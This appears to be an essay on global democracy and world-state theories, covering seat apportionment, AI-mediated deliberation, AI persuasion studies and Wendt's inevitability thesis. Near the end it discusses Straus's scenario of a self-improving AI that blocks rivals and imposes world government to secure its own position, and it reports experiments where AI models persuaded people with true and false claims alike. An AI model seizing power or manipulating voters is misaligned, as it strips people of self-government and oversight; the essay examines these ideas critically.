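European governments pooled a great deal of authority before most voters took an interest, and many voters resented the result. David Held, a British political theorist, and Daniele Archibugi, an Italian social scientist, thought that as authority moved above the nation state, democracy should move with it. Held worked out the theory in *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), and the two men called their project *cosmopolitan democracy*. They later admitted in *Cosmopolitan Democracy* that they had been repackaging old ideas, since writers from Kant to Falk had wanted a more accountable world politics. But when they began, many textbooks on international relations did not contain the word "democracy".

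### Layers above the state

They start from the principle that people should have a say in the decisions that affect them. National elections usually meet this standard well enough, because the voters are mostly the people who live with the results. Archibugi (2004), in *Cosmopolitan Democracy and its Critics*, gives an example of a decision that mainly put non-voters at risk. In 1995 and 1996 France tested nuclear weapons at Mururoa, an atoll in the South Pacific. An elected government made the decision under the rules of an old democracy. The French public received whatever security the tests provided, while people in the South Pacific bore the environmental risk. Those in French Polynesia could vote in French elections but made up less than 1 per cent of the French population, and people in neighbouring countries had no vote. Archibugi is surely right that the French would have reacted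 differently to tests around Paris.

He does not think making every state democratic would solve the problem. The number of states with elected governments rose from 41 in 1974 to about 120 by the early 2000s, but a democracy can still ignore foreigners. International organisations deal with many cross-border problems, but government officials dominate them, so these organisations tend to put the interests of states first.

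Held therefore wanted democratic institutions at several levels. Which level handled an issue would depend on how many people it affected, how seriously, and whether a lower level could deal with it just as well. Schools would stay local, countries that share a lake might manage it together, and climate change would go to a global body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his long-term programme included a global parliament, an international criminal court, the demilitarisation of states and a guaranteed annual income for everyone. Of these, only the court exists, and many states, including the United States, China and Russia, have not joined it.

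Held rejected a world state, but a global parliament that made binding laws for demilitarised countries would be hard to tell apart from a world federation. Scheuerman makes much the same criticism of proposals of this kind.

Richard Falk also opposes world government, but in "Toward Global Parliament" (2001) he and the legal scholar Andrew Strauss proposed a directly elected global assembly. Twenty to thirty countries from different regions would start it by treaty, and others could join later. The assembly would only advise at first, and it would gain powers as people came to see it as their representative. Falk and Strauss expected its members to form alliances across borders according to their interests and beliefs, so that a dispute about trade, for example, would not set one country against another. Their model was the European Parliament, which started out weak and now shares the power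 to make most EU law. But the European Parliament grew inside a Community whose governments were already making binding law together, and a global assembly would have no such lawmaking to share in.

### Eleven million people to a seat

Robert Dahl, one of the most influential theorists of democracy, argued in 1999 that international organisations could not be democratic. *Is global democracy possible?* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2011) quotes his prediction that an ordinary citizen's chances to take part in a world government's decisions would "diminish to the vanishing point". Dahl accepted that such a government might still do useful work, but thought that people should not call it democratic.

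A world parliament with 720 members, the same number as the European Parliament, would have one for every 11.5 million people, using the UN's population estimate of 8.3 billion for 2026. A member who talked to each constituent for fourteen minutes, without breaks, would need more than 300 years. The European Parliament has one member for every 625,000 of its roughly 450 million people. India's lower house has 543 members for nearly 1.5 billion people, or one for every 2.7 million. Each member of the world parliament would therefore represent about 18 times as many people as a member of the European Parliament, but only about four times as many as an Indian MP.

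Every way of sharing out the seats is unfair to someone. If each state had the same number of seats, as in the UN General Assembly, the 97 smallest states, with less than 4 per cent of the world's people, could outvote the other 96. The table shows roughly what a few countries would get under three other rules.

| Country | Seats strictly by population | One seat per state, the rest by population | Seats by the square root of population |
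|---|---|---|---|
| India | 128 | 95 | 33 |
| China | 123 | 91 | 33 |
| United States | 30 | 23 | 16 |
| Germany | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Malta | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Strict proportionality treats every person equally, but more than half of the UN's member states have too few people for a full seat and would have to share representatives with their neighbours. Guaranteeing each state one seat would avoid this, but a Maltese vote would then count for nearly thirty times as much as an Indian one. In the European Parliament, a Maltese vote counts for about nine times as much as a German one. The EU also guarantees every country at least six seats, and a world parliament that did the same would need at least 1,158 members.

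The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed the square-root rule in 1946. It gives each country seats in proportion to the square root of its population. Penrose noted that in a larger country each voter is less likely to decide how the country votes, but that this chance falls more slowly than the population grows. If every country's members vote as a bloc, the rule gives people everywhere about the same influence. It suits middle-sized countries. India and China would get only about a quarter of the seats they would get by population, so neither would have an obvious reason to agree.

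A harder problem is that China does not hold free national elections. If its government chose its 123 members, they would probably vote as it told them to, while members from democracies would be split. A parliament that admitted only freely elected members would exclude China, which has a sixth of the world's people and is one of the two leading AI powers.

None of these rules would have protected the people near Mururoa. French Polynesia has enough inhabitants for about a fortieth of a seat. A global majority might have stopped the French tests, but it might just as easily have approved them. The principle that people should have a say in what affects them therefore requires more than a global parliament, and Held's regional layers and courts matter at least as much.

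Dahl's earlier work partly answers his objection. In 1973 he and Edward Tufte wrote that democracy needs both citizens who can influence their government and a government with the capacity to do what they want. A reasonable democrat might give up some influence to gain capacity. Koenig-Archibugi notes that a strong voice in a national parliament is of little use on greenhouse gases if other countries' emissions decide the outcome. Dahl may have been right that a citizen would have almost no influence over a world government, but Belgians, for example, already have almost no influence on some questions.

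### The missing public and the uninformed voter

Many critics of global democracy also hold a version of John Stuart Mill's view that free institutions are "next to impossible" in a country of several nationalities, especially if people speak different languages, because they cannot form a common public opinion. These critics argue that people accept losing an election because they regard the winners as fellow citizens who might lose the next one, and because they have followed the same debate. Voters in Brazil and Indonesia have no shared newspapers, parties or political memories. Archibugi cites surveys in which 15 per cent of people named their region of the world or the whole world as their main identity, against 38 per cent who named their nation and 47 per cent their locality. He takes this as a sign that national loyalty is weaker than its defenders suppose. The surveys are weaker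 evidence for a global public, since the 15 per cent includes people who feel mainly European or African.

Ilya Somin, an American law professor, also argues in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that voters would understand a world government even less than they understand national ones. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study politics, and many Americans cannot name the three branches of their government. Somin calls this rational ignorance. Voters have more to learn when a government is larger and more complicated, and under a world government Americans, Africans and Chinese would all have to judge policies for one another's homelands. Somin prefers to let people choose a government by moving to another country, which a world state would make impossible.

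Somin's argument combines two claims, and only one of them gets much stronger as the electorate grows. The chance that one vote decides a national election is already so small that making it smaller should hardly change how much people read. If the incentive argument is right, voters are already poorly informed in electorates far smaller than eight billion. But voters learn a good deal about their own country without trying, from prices, hospitals, conversations and the evening news, and they would learn much less about the rest of the world this way. A federation could limit the problem by deciding only a few global questions, although these would include some of the most technical ones, such as the control of dangerous AI.

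### Are the usual preconditions necessary?

In a 2011 article, Koenig-Archibugi tests the sceptics' claims against the record of existing countries. He treats global democracy as possible unless it would fail to meet a condition that research has shown to be necessary for democracy. This is a low bar, since something possible can still be very unlikely, but it is relevant because Dahl and others had said that global democracy was impossible.

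He finds that most of the supposed conditions are helpful at best:

- **Homogeneity.** A study of 166 countries by M. Steven Fish and Robin Brooks found no significant effect of ethnic, linguistic or religious division on democracy.
- **Wealth.** Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that countries became democratic at almost any level of income between 1950 and 1990. Rich democracies did last longer than poor ones.
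- **Equality.** Brazil and South Africa were democracies with levels of inequality close to that of the whole world. On the Gini scale, where 0 means complete equality and 100 means that one person has everything, they scored about 59 in the late 1990s, against 64 for the world.
- **Small size.** Andrew Rose studied more than 200 countries over forty years and found that larger ones scored slightly better on most measures of democracy, after allowing for 27 other factors.

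India lacks several of these conditions. When Koenig-Archibugi wrote, it was poor and rigidly divided by caste, and it had nearly 1.2 billion people. Its 1991 census counted 114 languages, and only about 40 per cent of the population spoke Hindi as their main language. Yet almost 60 per cent of its more than 700 million eligible voters voted in the 2009 election. India is therefore a counterexample to Mill's claim that people who speak different languages cannot run a representative government together.

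India's example looks a little weaker than it did in 2011. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, has classed India as "partly free" since 2021, mainly because of pressure on the press, critics of the government and Muslims. But the ruling party lost its majority in the 2024 election and had to govern in a coalition, which suggests that Indian voters can still restrain their rulers.

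One condition did survive Koenig-Archibugi's test. Democracy needs enough central authority to protect people's rights and see that laws are obeyed, which the world lacks. He argues that this authority does not need a monopoly of force, and points to the early United States and to the EU, where compliance with the law is high although the Union has no army or police force to compel it. The EU is the better example, because the early United States went on to fight a civil war. But EU law still depends on national courts and police, which mostly do as it requires.

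In his later book *The Universal Republic* (2024), Koenig-Archibugi asked how long a democratic world state would last. He trained a statistical model on data from most of the world's countries over 120 years, which selected the economic, cultural and social features that best predicted whether a democracy survived. He then applied the model to an imaginary country with the features of the whole world. In a summary of the results, he reported that this country's democracy would be about as likely to last as the average democracy since 1900.

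This is much better evidence than Kant or Rawls offered for the opposite view, but no data can show how a democracy would fare without neighbours. Every democracy in the model had them. Some helped it survive, through trade, pressure or example, while others threatened it. The model can estimate what happens to diverse, unequal and populous countries in a world of many states. Applying the result to a world state, which would have no neighbours, means assuming that this difference does not matter much, and the sceptics think it matters more than anything else. The average democracy since 1900 was also not especially safe. Democracy collapsed in Germany, Italy and Chile, for example.

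Koenig-Archibugi also cites a survey of around 42,000 people in seventeen countries, where majorities in every country except the United States supported a democratic world government. He concedes that many might change their minds once they considered what it involved. The American federalists also had majority support in polls in 1946, but it helped them little.

### What European elections show

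Europeans have elected a parliament across national borders since 1979, which is the nearest thing to an experiment in world democracy. Turnout fell from 62 per cent in that first election to under 43 per cent in 2014, even though successive treaties gave the Parliament more power. It fell partly because the countries that joined the union had lower turnout in all their elections. Turnout recovered to about 51 per cent in 2019 and stayed there in 2024, but it varied widely between countries. In 2024, 89 per cent of voters took part in Belgium, where voting is compulsory, and 21 per cent in Croatia.

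The political scientists Karlheinz Reif and Hermann Schmitt called European Parliament elections "second-order" in 1980. Voters choose among national parties, mostly on national questions, and often vote to punish their own government. This supports the sceptics, because people elect the Parliament together without sharing a debate. A world election might well become nearly two hundred separate national debates held in the same month.

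Once elected, though, the members behave much as Falk and Strauss predicted. They sit in political groups rather than national delegations, and studies find that party predicts their votes better than nationality on most questions. Parties that want to return powers to national governments have also won many seats, which they use to oppose the Union from inside. A parliament for many countries can apparently function without much of a common public, at least where the countries are fairly similar and people can direct most of their anger at a national government.

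### A machine that drafts common ground

Artificial intelligence could change some of this because it can read what millions of people write, which no representative can do. The political scientist James Fishkin has argued that equal votes, wide participation and careful discussion are all desirable in a democracy but hard to combine. A referendum gives the first two, and a citizens' assembly of a few hundred people gives equality and discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* whether AI could help provide all three. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and several helped build the system on which the paper is based, the Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, who made reasoned public discussion central to his theory of democracy.

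In the original experiment, published in 2024, groups of up to five people in Britain answered a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure took about fifteen minutes:

1. Each person writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predicted rankings as if they were ballots.
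4. The group sees the best drafts, ranks them itself, and writes criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement in the same way, and the group votes again.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of people acting as mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share at just over 56 per cent. The groups were also less divided afterwards. The first-round statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the statements written after the criticisms gave minorities somewhat more weight. The machine produced its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took minutes.

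A lead of six points in groups of five would not matter much, since people can mediate among five others without help. The machine would be more useful if it could do the same for thousands, but nobody has shown that it can. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then treating the tables' statements as the opinions of a smaller group. Ten levels of this would be enough to include everyone on earth. But a view held by one person in ten would have about one supporter at each table. If the first round of statements left it out, it would not reach later rounds, and the view of 800 million people could disappear from the result without anyone having decided to ignore them. Tessler and colleagues also warn that the final statement might be too bland to mean anything, and that nobody could easily check whether it rested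 on opinions the model had made up.

Language is another difficulty. The experiment took place entirely in Britain, and models tend to be less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language. If a model predicts someone's preferences wrongly, that person's vote in effect does not count.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation* reports that a critic named Volpe argued in 2025 that a system built to maximise agreement rests on a misunderstanding of Habermas, for whom discussion need not end in consensus. This matters for world politics, where an agreed text often hides a disagreement that returns later. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that although AI makes mediation faster, participants must still read, write and come back, and most people will not give politics that much time. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.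 This would save people time, but it would remove most of them from the discussion, and they would have to trust whoever built their representatives.

The system also does not answer Somin's objection. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants and assumes they already know the subject. Tessler and colleagues suggest a separate AI tutor. This might help, but language models are now very good at steering people's opinions, and the tutor would need to teach without doing so.

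### A machine that out-argues champions

The best evidence for this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared leading AI models with human persuaders of increasing skill. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for about fourteen minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

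AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any group of humans. Random members of the public moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, winners of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics and had spent about eight hours preparing. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

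The AI seems to have won mainly because it wrote more. It produced nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 50. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced it to write short messages at human speed, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters. Conversations with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable claims each, compared with about 12 for the slowed-down version. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

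A fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), an experimental study in the United States, Canada and Poland found that AI agents could persuade voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

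These results do not mean that a chatbot could swing any election, because the participants were paid to read the messages and voters can ignore them. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. But a campaign only needs the effect to last until people vote, so it can reach them in the last weeks before an election, and an AI can hold all of a representative's 11.5 million conversations at the same time.

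A world election would suit such a campaign. The AI's advantage over people was larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more), and Somin is probably right that voters would know less about global questions than about national ones. Giving both sides equal access to AI would not remove the danger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if both sides rely on the same few models, the companies that build them can tilt the result by deciding which positions the models can be used to argue for. Most of the leading models come from the United States and China, so a few firms in those two countries could affect the makeup of a world parliament elected this way more than any rule for allocating its seats.

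## The claim that a world state is inevitable, 1978–2025

A few scholars have argued that a world state is coming whatever anyone decides. Most of the writers so far thought people would have to decide to build one. The simplest argument for inevitability is that the number of independent political communities has been falling and, if it keeps falling, must eventually reach one. Robert Carneiro, an American anthropologist, estimated in 1978 that there were about 600,000 of them in 1000 BC. Today there are about 200.

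The projected date of a world state depends on whether the number of communities is falling at a steady rate or an increasing one. A steady decline from Carneiro's figure to today's would mean that the number halves about every 260 years and reaches one around AD 4000. Carneiro's own projection, about AD 2300, assumes that the decline is speeding up. Similar projections by other anthropologists run into the fifth millennium. The starting date is also uncertain. Alexander Wendt's *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) dates Carneiro's 600,000 communities to 1000 BC, but his 2015 talk at Hiram College, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, places them 5,000 years ago, which would move the steady-rate date to about AD 5300.

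The number of states has also been rising. The United Nations began with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because the colonial empires, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Wendt takes this as support for his theory. In 1945 most people lived in empires that did not treat them as full members, and he argues that peoples will join a larger union willingly only after others have accepted them as independent. This may be true, but it ruins the statistical argument, because the number of states can't be evidence that the world is uniting if a rise and a fall both count as signs of it.

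In a 2015 talk, Wendt challenged doubters to explain why the long consolidation of states should ever stop, perhaps with two states left to balance each other for ever. One explanation is that much of the consolidation happened through conquest, and Wendt says in the same talk that states now regard conquest as completely illegitimate. If he is right, the main cause of the trend has gone, and it can continue only if states start merging by consent.

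### A process with a destination

A trend can end, so Wendt needs more than a trend to show that a world state is inevitable. He calls his theory *teleological*, meaning that it explains a process by the end towards which it develops. He compares this to the growth of an animal. A puppy does not try to become a dog, but it will become one unless illness or death prevents it, and nobody could fully explain its growth without knowing what an adult dog is. Scientists have mostly rejected such explanations since the seventeenth century, but Wendt thinks modern work on self-organising systems makes them respectable again.

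In such a system, order appears without anybody planning it. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 how a white neighbourhood could become entirely black even though almost none of the white families objected to living in a mixed one. The least tolerant white family leaves when the first black family arrives, which changes the mix and prompts the next family to leave, and so on. Wendt adds that the system as a whole limits what its parts can do. In a world without a common authority, for example, a state that neglects its defences may not survive.

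When an arrangement produces trouble that it cannot contain, the system develops tighter rules, which solve the old problem but may create a new one. The process stops only at an arrangement that can contain any trouble it produces. Wendt denies that this makes the future cause the present. He says the instability of each arrangement drives the change. His claim of inevitability therefore amounts to two separate claims, that every arrangement short of a world state is unstable and that a world state is stable.

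### War and recognition

One source of instability is the growing destructiveness of war. Herz and Deudney had already argued that missiles and nuclear weapons leave states unable to protect their people. Deudney treated new weapons as coming from outside the system of states, but Wendt argues that the system itself produces them. States that cannot trust each other look for a technological lead, and when one gains it, the others must match it or risk defeat. Weapons therefore keep improving as long as there is no authority above states.

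Wendt concedes that this alone would not produce a world state. Nuclear powers can deter each other, and may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. Even if all of them would be safer under a common power, none can trust the others enough to submit first. What states want also has to change, and Wendt uses the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's idea of a *struggle for recognition* to explain why it would.

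To recognise someone, in this sense, is to accept that you may not treat them however you like and that you owe them reasons if you harm them. A slave is not recognised in this way, and neither is an enemy in a lawless war. Wendt thinks that people want recognition about as much as they want physical safety. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why anyone fights in a war or joins a revolution.

People would often rather receive recognition than give it, but Wendt argues that arrangements in which only one side is recognized do not last, because holding down people who resent their position takes a lot of resources. Hegel argued that a master also gains nothing of value from a slave's respect, because he does not value the slave's opinion. Recognition is worth much only when an equal gives it freely, and people get that kind of recognition by giving it in return.

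The same struggle takes place between groups. People with full rights at home can still die in a foreign bombing raid because they belong to the wrong country, so their recognition is incomplete as long as war is possible. Wendt also thinks that recognising others gradually creates a "we". When European states accepted one another's sovereignty in 1648, they also became members of a society with rules, and they were willing to defend that society against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire.

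A world state would not have to satisfy every wish for esteem. Wendt separates *thin* recognition, which is equal standing under the law, from *thick* recognition, which is respect for whatever makes a person or people special. Struggles over thick recognition would continue forever, but under a world state they would be ordinary politics.

### The five stages

| Stage | What states accept | Why Wendt thinks it cannot last |
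|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing; each regards the others as enemies | Strong states conquer weak ones, and equals wear each other out |
| Society of states | Each other's sovereignty, though they may still fight limited wars | Wars cost more and more, and people do not want to die in them |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes; foreigners begin to count as individuals | No state has to help the victim of an attack |
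| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any state can leave, rearm and stop recognising the others |
| World state | A common authority whose decisions about force are binding | Wendt considers this stage stable |

These stages are problems to solve, and they follow no fixed timetable. States may skip some or fall back to earlier ones, as they did in the Second World War. Wendt argues that even an Axis victory would have changed only the route to a world state, because the conquered peoples would have broken away or the conquerors would have had to accept them as equals.

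Anyone who conquers the whole world from the first stage faces the same choice. Wendt takes the monopoly on legitimate force in his definition of the state from the sociologist Max Weber. He takes from Hegel the idea that a properly formed state also makes its members recognise each other as equals. Wendt calls a world state that meets only Weber's standard an *empire*. It might last for some time, and its subjects might even come to think it legitimate, but he expects it to break up in the long run. But if the conqueror recognised everyone as equals, the result would be a stable world state, without the stages in between.

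Wendt explains the move from world society to collective security with an example of three countries. A and B share a peaceful border, and C threatens B but not A. If C conquers B, A will have an enemy next door, so A has a reason to defend B, and B has the same reason to defend A. He thinks states that see this will survive more often than states that do not. He cites NATO's survival after the Cold War as an example of a common identity that already works in one region.

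The last step is the hardest, because it might seem enough for states to reliably defend each other. Wendt replies that a sovereign state keeps the right to change its mind and kill the people it used to protect. He holds that genuine recognition is a matter of "obligation, not charity", so a common power must be able to enforce it. States that already treat each other as equals would have no honest reason to refuse such a power, and memories of earlier wars, or of a regional nuclear war that has yet to happen, would discourage them from going back.

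But such states might have an honest reason, which is that they trust each other more than they would trust the enforcer. Wendt's argument requires them to trust each other enough to disarm before a common authority, but not enough to do without one. He is right that promises between sovereign states can break, but it doesn't follow that states will consider a power able to crush any of them safer.

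Wendt recognises that great powers have the most to lose. He expects smaller states and armed groups to obtain deadlier weapons, and middling powers to unite into new great powers, until it becomes too dangerous to deny them equality. He guesses that a world state will emerge in "100–200(?) years", but says his argument does not depend on the figure. In a January 2003 draft, he had guessed within 100 years.

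### What would count against the theory

Wendt suggests looking for evidence in the long record of political consolidation, in the histories of existing states, and in computer models of competing states, though he admits that none of this would be decisive. In his 2015 talk, he also cited the deepening of the European Union and great powers' growing habit of asking the United Nations to authorise their wars. Britain has since left the European Union, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 without UN authorisation. Neither event refutes his theory, because it has no deadline and allows for setbacks.

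This makes the claim nearly impossible to test within a lifetime. Over a longer period, it would look much weaker if an earlier stage lasted, such as many centuries of peace under nuclear deterrence or a voluntary alliance that no member ever betrayed. It would also look much weaker if a world state kept collapsing for internal reasons, because history would then move in cycles and have no final stage.

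Wendt considers several reasons why a world state might collapse. The oddest follows from his own premise that nobody can have a secure identity without recognition from someone else, since a state that included everyone would have no outsider to recognise it. He answers that its members would recognise it, and that it could define itself against the past instead of against foreigners, as Germany today defines itself partly against the Nazi state. This is ingenious, but the example doesn't show that a past is enough, because Germany also has neighbours.

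### Whether people can refuse

Wendt had made his name by arguing that anarchy is "what states make of it". This is the central idea of *constructivism*, the school of international relations which holds that states' interests depend on shared ideas that people can change. Constructivists were therefore surprised when he called a world state inevitable. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, argued that for a constructivist a world state is possible, but history can also move backwards. Calling the outcome inevitable, Shannon argued, drew attention away from the conditions that might bring it about.

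Wendt had anticipated this objection. He argued that only the destination is fixed, and that human choices decide which route the world takes, how long it takes and how many people suffer on the way. He also warned that people who believe in an inevitable future may start wars to hurry it along, and gave Nazism and Bolshevism as examples of such faith. He advised governments to take part in international institutions now and get the best deal they could in the coming constitution.

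This reply works for most of the theory but not for the final step, where Wendt says it is clear which decision rational great powers "should make". That is advice, and states often ignore good advice. By 2015 Wendt had come close to conceding the point. He said that the explanatory argument now needed a moral one, that nobody could force the United States to join, and that Americans would have to choose between their national identity and their liberal principles.

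Wendt's moral argument starts from a world in which every country has become a liberal democracy at peace with the rest. Liberals believe that nobody may kill innocent people, yet sovereignty lets each state decide for itself when to kill foreigners. Supporters of democracy believe that those who hold power should answer to the people it affects, but Iraqis had no say in the American invasion of 2003. Wendt compares the dead Iraqi civilians to bystanders killed in an army operation against gangs in Cleveland, which no American government would get away with. He expects the contradiction between these beliefs and sovereignty to become unbearable.

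It might, although democracies have lived with it for two centuries. The argument also depends on democracy first spreading to the whole world, and democracy has been losing ground for most of the time since the mid-2000s. The argument still gives liberal democrats a reason to want a world state, but it doesn't show that one is inevitable.

Another objection is based on *path dependence*, in which an early event, sometimes a chance one, can set institutions on a course that becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts. An article published by E-International Relations argues that this undermines any theory in which history moves towards a fixed goal, including Wendt's. The objection is strong because Wendt's own mechanism relies on self-reinforcing changes, and the same kind of feedback could entrench two hostile blocs, or nuclear deterrence, as easily as a common identity.

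Critics who draw on the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott reject the idea that politics has a destination. Oakeshott described politics as a voyage with "neither starting-place nor appointed destination", in which people keep afloat by adapting inherited practices. On this view, "world state" names an unresolved dispute within international politics about how far states make the system and how far it makes them. Its participants can change the terms of the dispute, so a theorist cannot predict how it will end. This is a more radical form of Shannon's objection because it also rules out confident predictions that the world will never unite.

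In *Why a World State Is Unnecessary*, the Polish political philosopher W. Julian Korab-Karpowicz disputes the last stage of Wendt's process. He accepts that global problems need more cooperation and better global governance, but denies that states must submit to a common government to get them. If he is right, the process could stop at collective security. Wendt would answer that collective security still leaves the great powers free to use force as they please. That danger is real, but it shows only that collective security could fail, as a world state also could.

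### A different account of what people want

Burns, a political scientist at Baylor University, attacked the theory's account of human motives in *What's Wrong With a World State* (2015). Speaking opposite Wendt at Hiram College, he dismissed the claim of inevitability in a sentence, then turned to whether anyone should want a world state. He argued that people learn courage, honesty and self-government from particular nations and religious traditions, which make demands on them and sometimes require them to fight. Churchill could call on the British in 1940 to make this "their finest hour", but in Burns's view a world without separate countries would give nobody such an opportunity.

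Burns also expected a state founded on equal recognition to become intrusive. To stop people from treating one another as inferior, in private as well as in public, it would end up supervising churches, families and opinions. The differences that survived would matter about as much as "flavors of ice cream". This prediction goes well beyond Wendt's proposal, since his world state would control only organised violence, and citizens can have equal standing under the law without admiring each other.

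Burns is more persuasive when he complains that followers of Hegel hear a demand for recognition in everything their opponents say. He quotes Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, who condemned democracy because it separates religion from the state. Al-Zarqawi was not asking democrats to accept him as an equal. Wendt, however, told the same audience that al-Qaeda's campaign to protect Islamic civilisation was a kind of struggle for recognition.

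If recognition includes every motive for which people fight, Wendt cannot use it to predict when they will stop. If it means only a wish for equal standing, a world of equal states would not satisfy the people who care more about something else, such as obedience to God, glory or power over their neighbours. Wendt treats those who would attack such a world as criminals whom the others will restrain, but he gives no reason why the attackers must always be the weaker side.

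### Artificial intelligence as the driver

Ira Straus brings the date of a world government much closer. Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, a post on the blog of the Center for War/Peace Studies, begins with the failure of every other attempt. For more than a century people have campaigned for a world federation, while dangerous technologies have multiplied faster than anyone could control them. Straus doubts that human beings will ever close the gap, and expects AI to close it instead:

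1. If artificial general intelligence is possible, people will build it.
2. It will redesign itself and improve at enormous speed.
3. The first such system will outrun all the others and stop rivals from emerging.
4. It will set up a world government, both to keep the world stable and to secure its own position.

Straus calls relying on this a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. He thinks the result could be the worst tyranny in history. He thinks it could also be an unusually free society, because an AI that could detect dangerous acts very precisely might leave everyone else alone. He expects relations between the AI and people to be federal rather than democratic, because giving such unequal beings equal votes seems absurd to him.

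Straus supports the first step with the principle that whatever is possible becomes inevitable, given enough time. This is false, because an event such as nuclear war may never happen if its yearly chance shrinks fast enough. Two things can also both be possible when either would prevent the other. Straus admits that human extinction could come before artificial general intelligence, and a lasting ban could also prevent the technology. The third step, in which a single project becomes dominant, is a forecast about one technology and not a tendency of history. For the fourth, he offers a plausible motive but no evidence that a real system would act on it.

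Wendt's theory offers a stronger reason to think that AI might bring a world state closer. The race between the United States and China fits his account of rivals who must match each other's technology. AI could also give destructive power to more actors, including small states and private groups, and Wendt expects this pressure to lead the great powers to accept a world state. But he says that war becomes more damaging mainly between equals. When one side gains a large advantage, it tends to expand by conquering the weaker, as Europeans did with gunpowder and artillery. Whether AI encourages agreement or conquest would therefore depend on how quickly rivals caught up.

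The other half of Wendt's mechanism, a shared identity, is harder to speed up. Americans and Chinese would have to see each other as members of the same "we". Europeans needed two world wars and decades of shared institutions to get part of the way. If AI makes war much more dangerous within ten years while identities still take generations to change, it would leave less time for Wendt's process without speeding it up.

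AI could also allow a world state to form without mutual recognition. In 2015 Wendt dismissed world conquest because he thought that if the United States could not manage it, nobody else could. A country with a large enough lead in AI might be able to. By Wendt's reasoning, its empire would still fail because its subjects would be expensive to control and their forced respect would not satisfy their rulers. Cheap machine surveillance and machine soldiers would weaken the first reason. Human rulers might still be dissatisfied, but nothing in Hegel's argument suggests that they would give up power because of it.

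If the ruler were an AI, the second reason might not apply. The system Straus describes pursues stability and its own security, and it could achieve both without caring what anyone thought of it. By Wendt's definition, it would not be a state unless people accepted its rule as rightful, because he classes groups that rule by violence alone with armed gangs. But it could still govern the world, and if it did so indefinitely, Wendt would have been wrong about where history was going, even though only one independent government remained.

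Straus hopes that such a system would tolerate human freedom, and one argument he lists is that it would need a variety of voices to correct its mistakes. That need might protect people for as long as their advice was useful. In Wendt's terms, the tolerance would be charity, because people could not enforce it once the system could correct its mistakes without them.

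## Catastrophe or tyranny: weighing global government, 1945–2024

If a world government is not inevitable, people have to decide whether they want one, and much of that decision depends on how they weigh the risk of war against the risk of tyranny. Einstein feared another war more than a world tyranny, while Kant thought a universal despotism would be worse than separate states that might go to war. Neither asked how likely the two disasters were, or how much a world government would change the odds.

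George Orwell thought the atomic bomb could bring tyranny without any world government. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the weekly Tribune in October 1945, he argued that despots do well when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as weapons of tyranny, and rifles, longbows and hand grenades as weapons of democracy. Only a few governments could make the bomb, so he expected "two or three monstrous super-states" to divide the world, each unable to conquer the others but safe from overthrow by its own subjects.

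In the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013), the columnist Michael Hiltzik objects that Orwell did not foresee what would happen when one of the super-states collapsed. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 while it still had thousands of nuclear weapons. Orwell's rule helps explain why revolts fail, but it does not account for rulers who lose the will to go on. Orwell's article is still a useful warning that a world without a world government also risks tyranny.

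### The urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the fear of catastrophe in its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he puts down to luck, and a ball cannot be put back once it is drawn.

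Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to illustrate what he means by luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have worked it out. Governments would have had to confiscate glass and batteries, and some people would still have destroyed cities for revenge, for ransom or just to see what happened.

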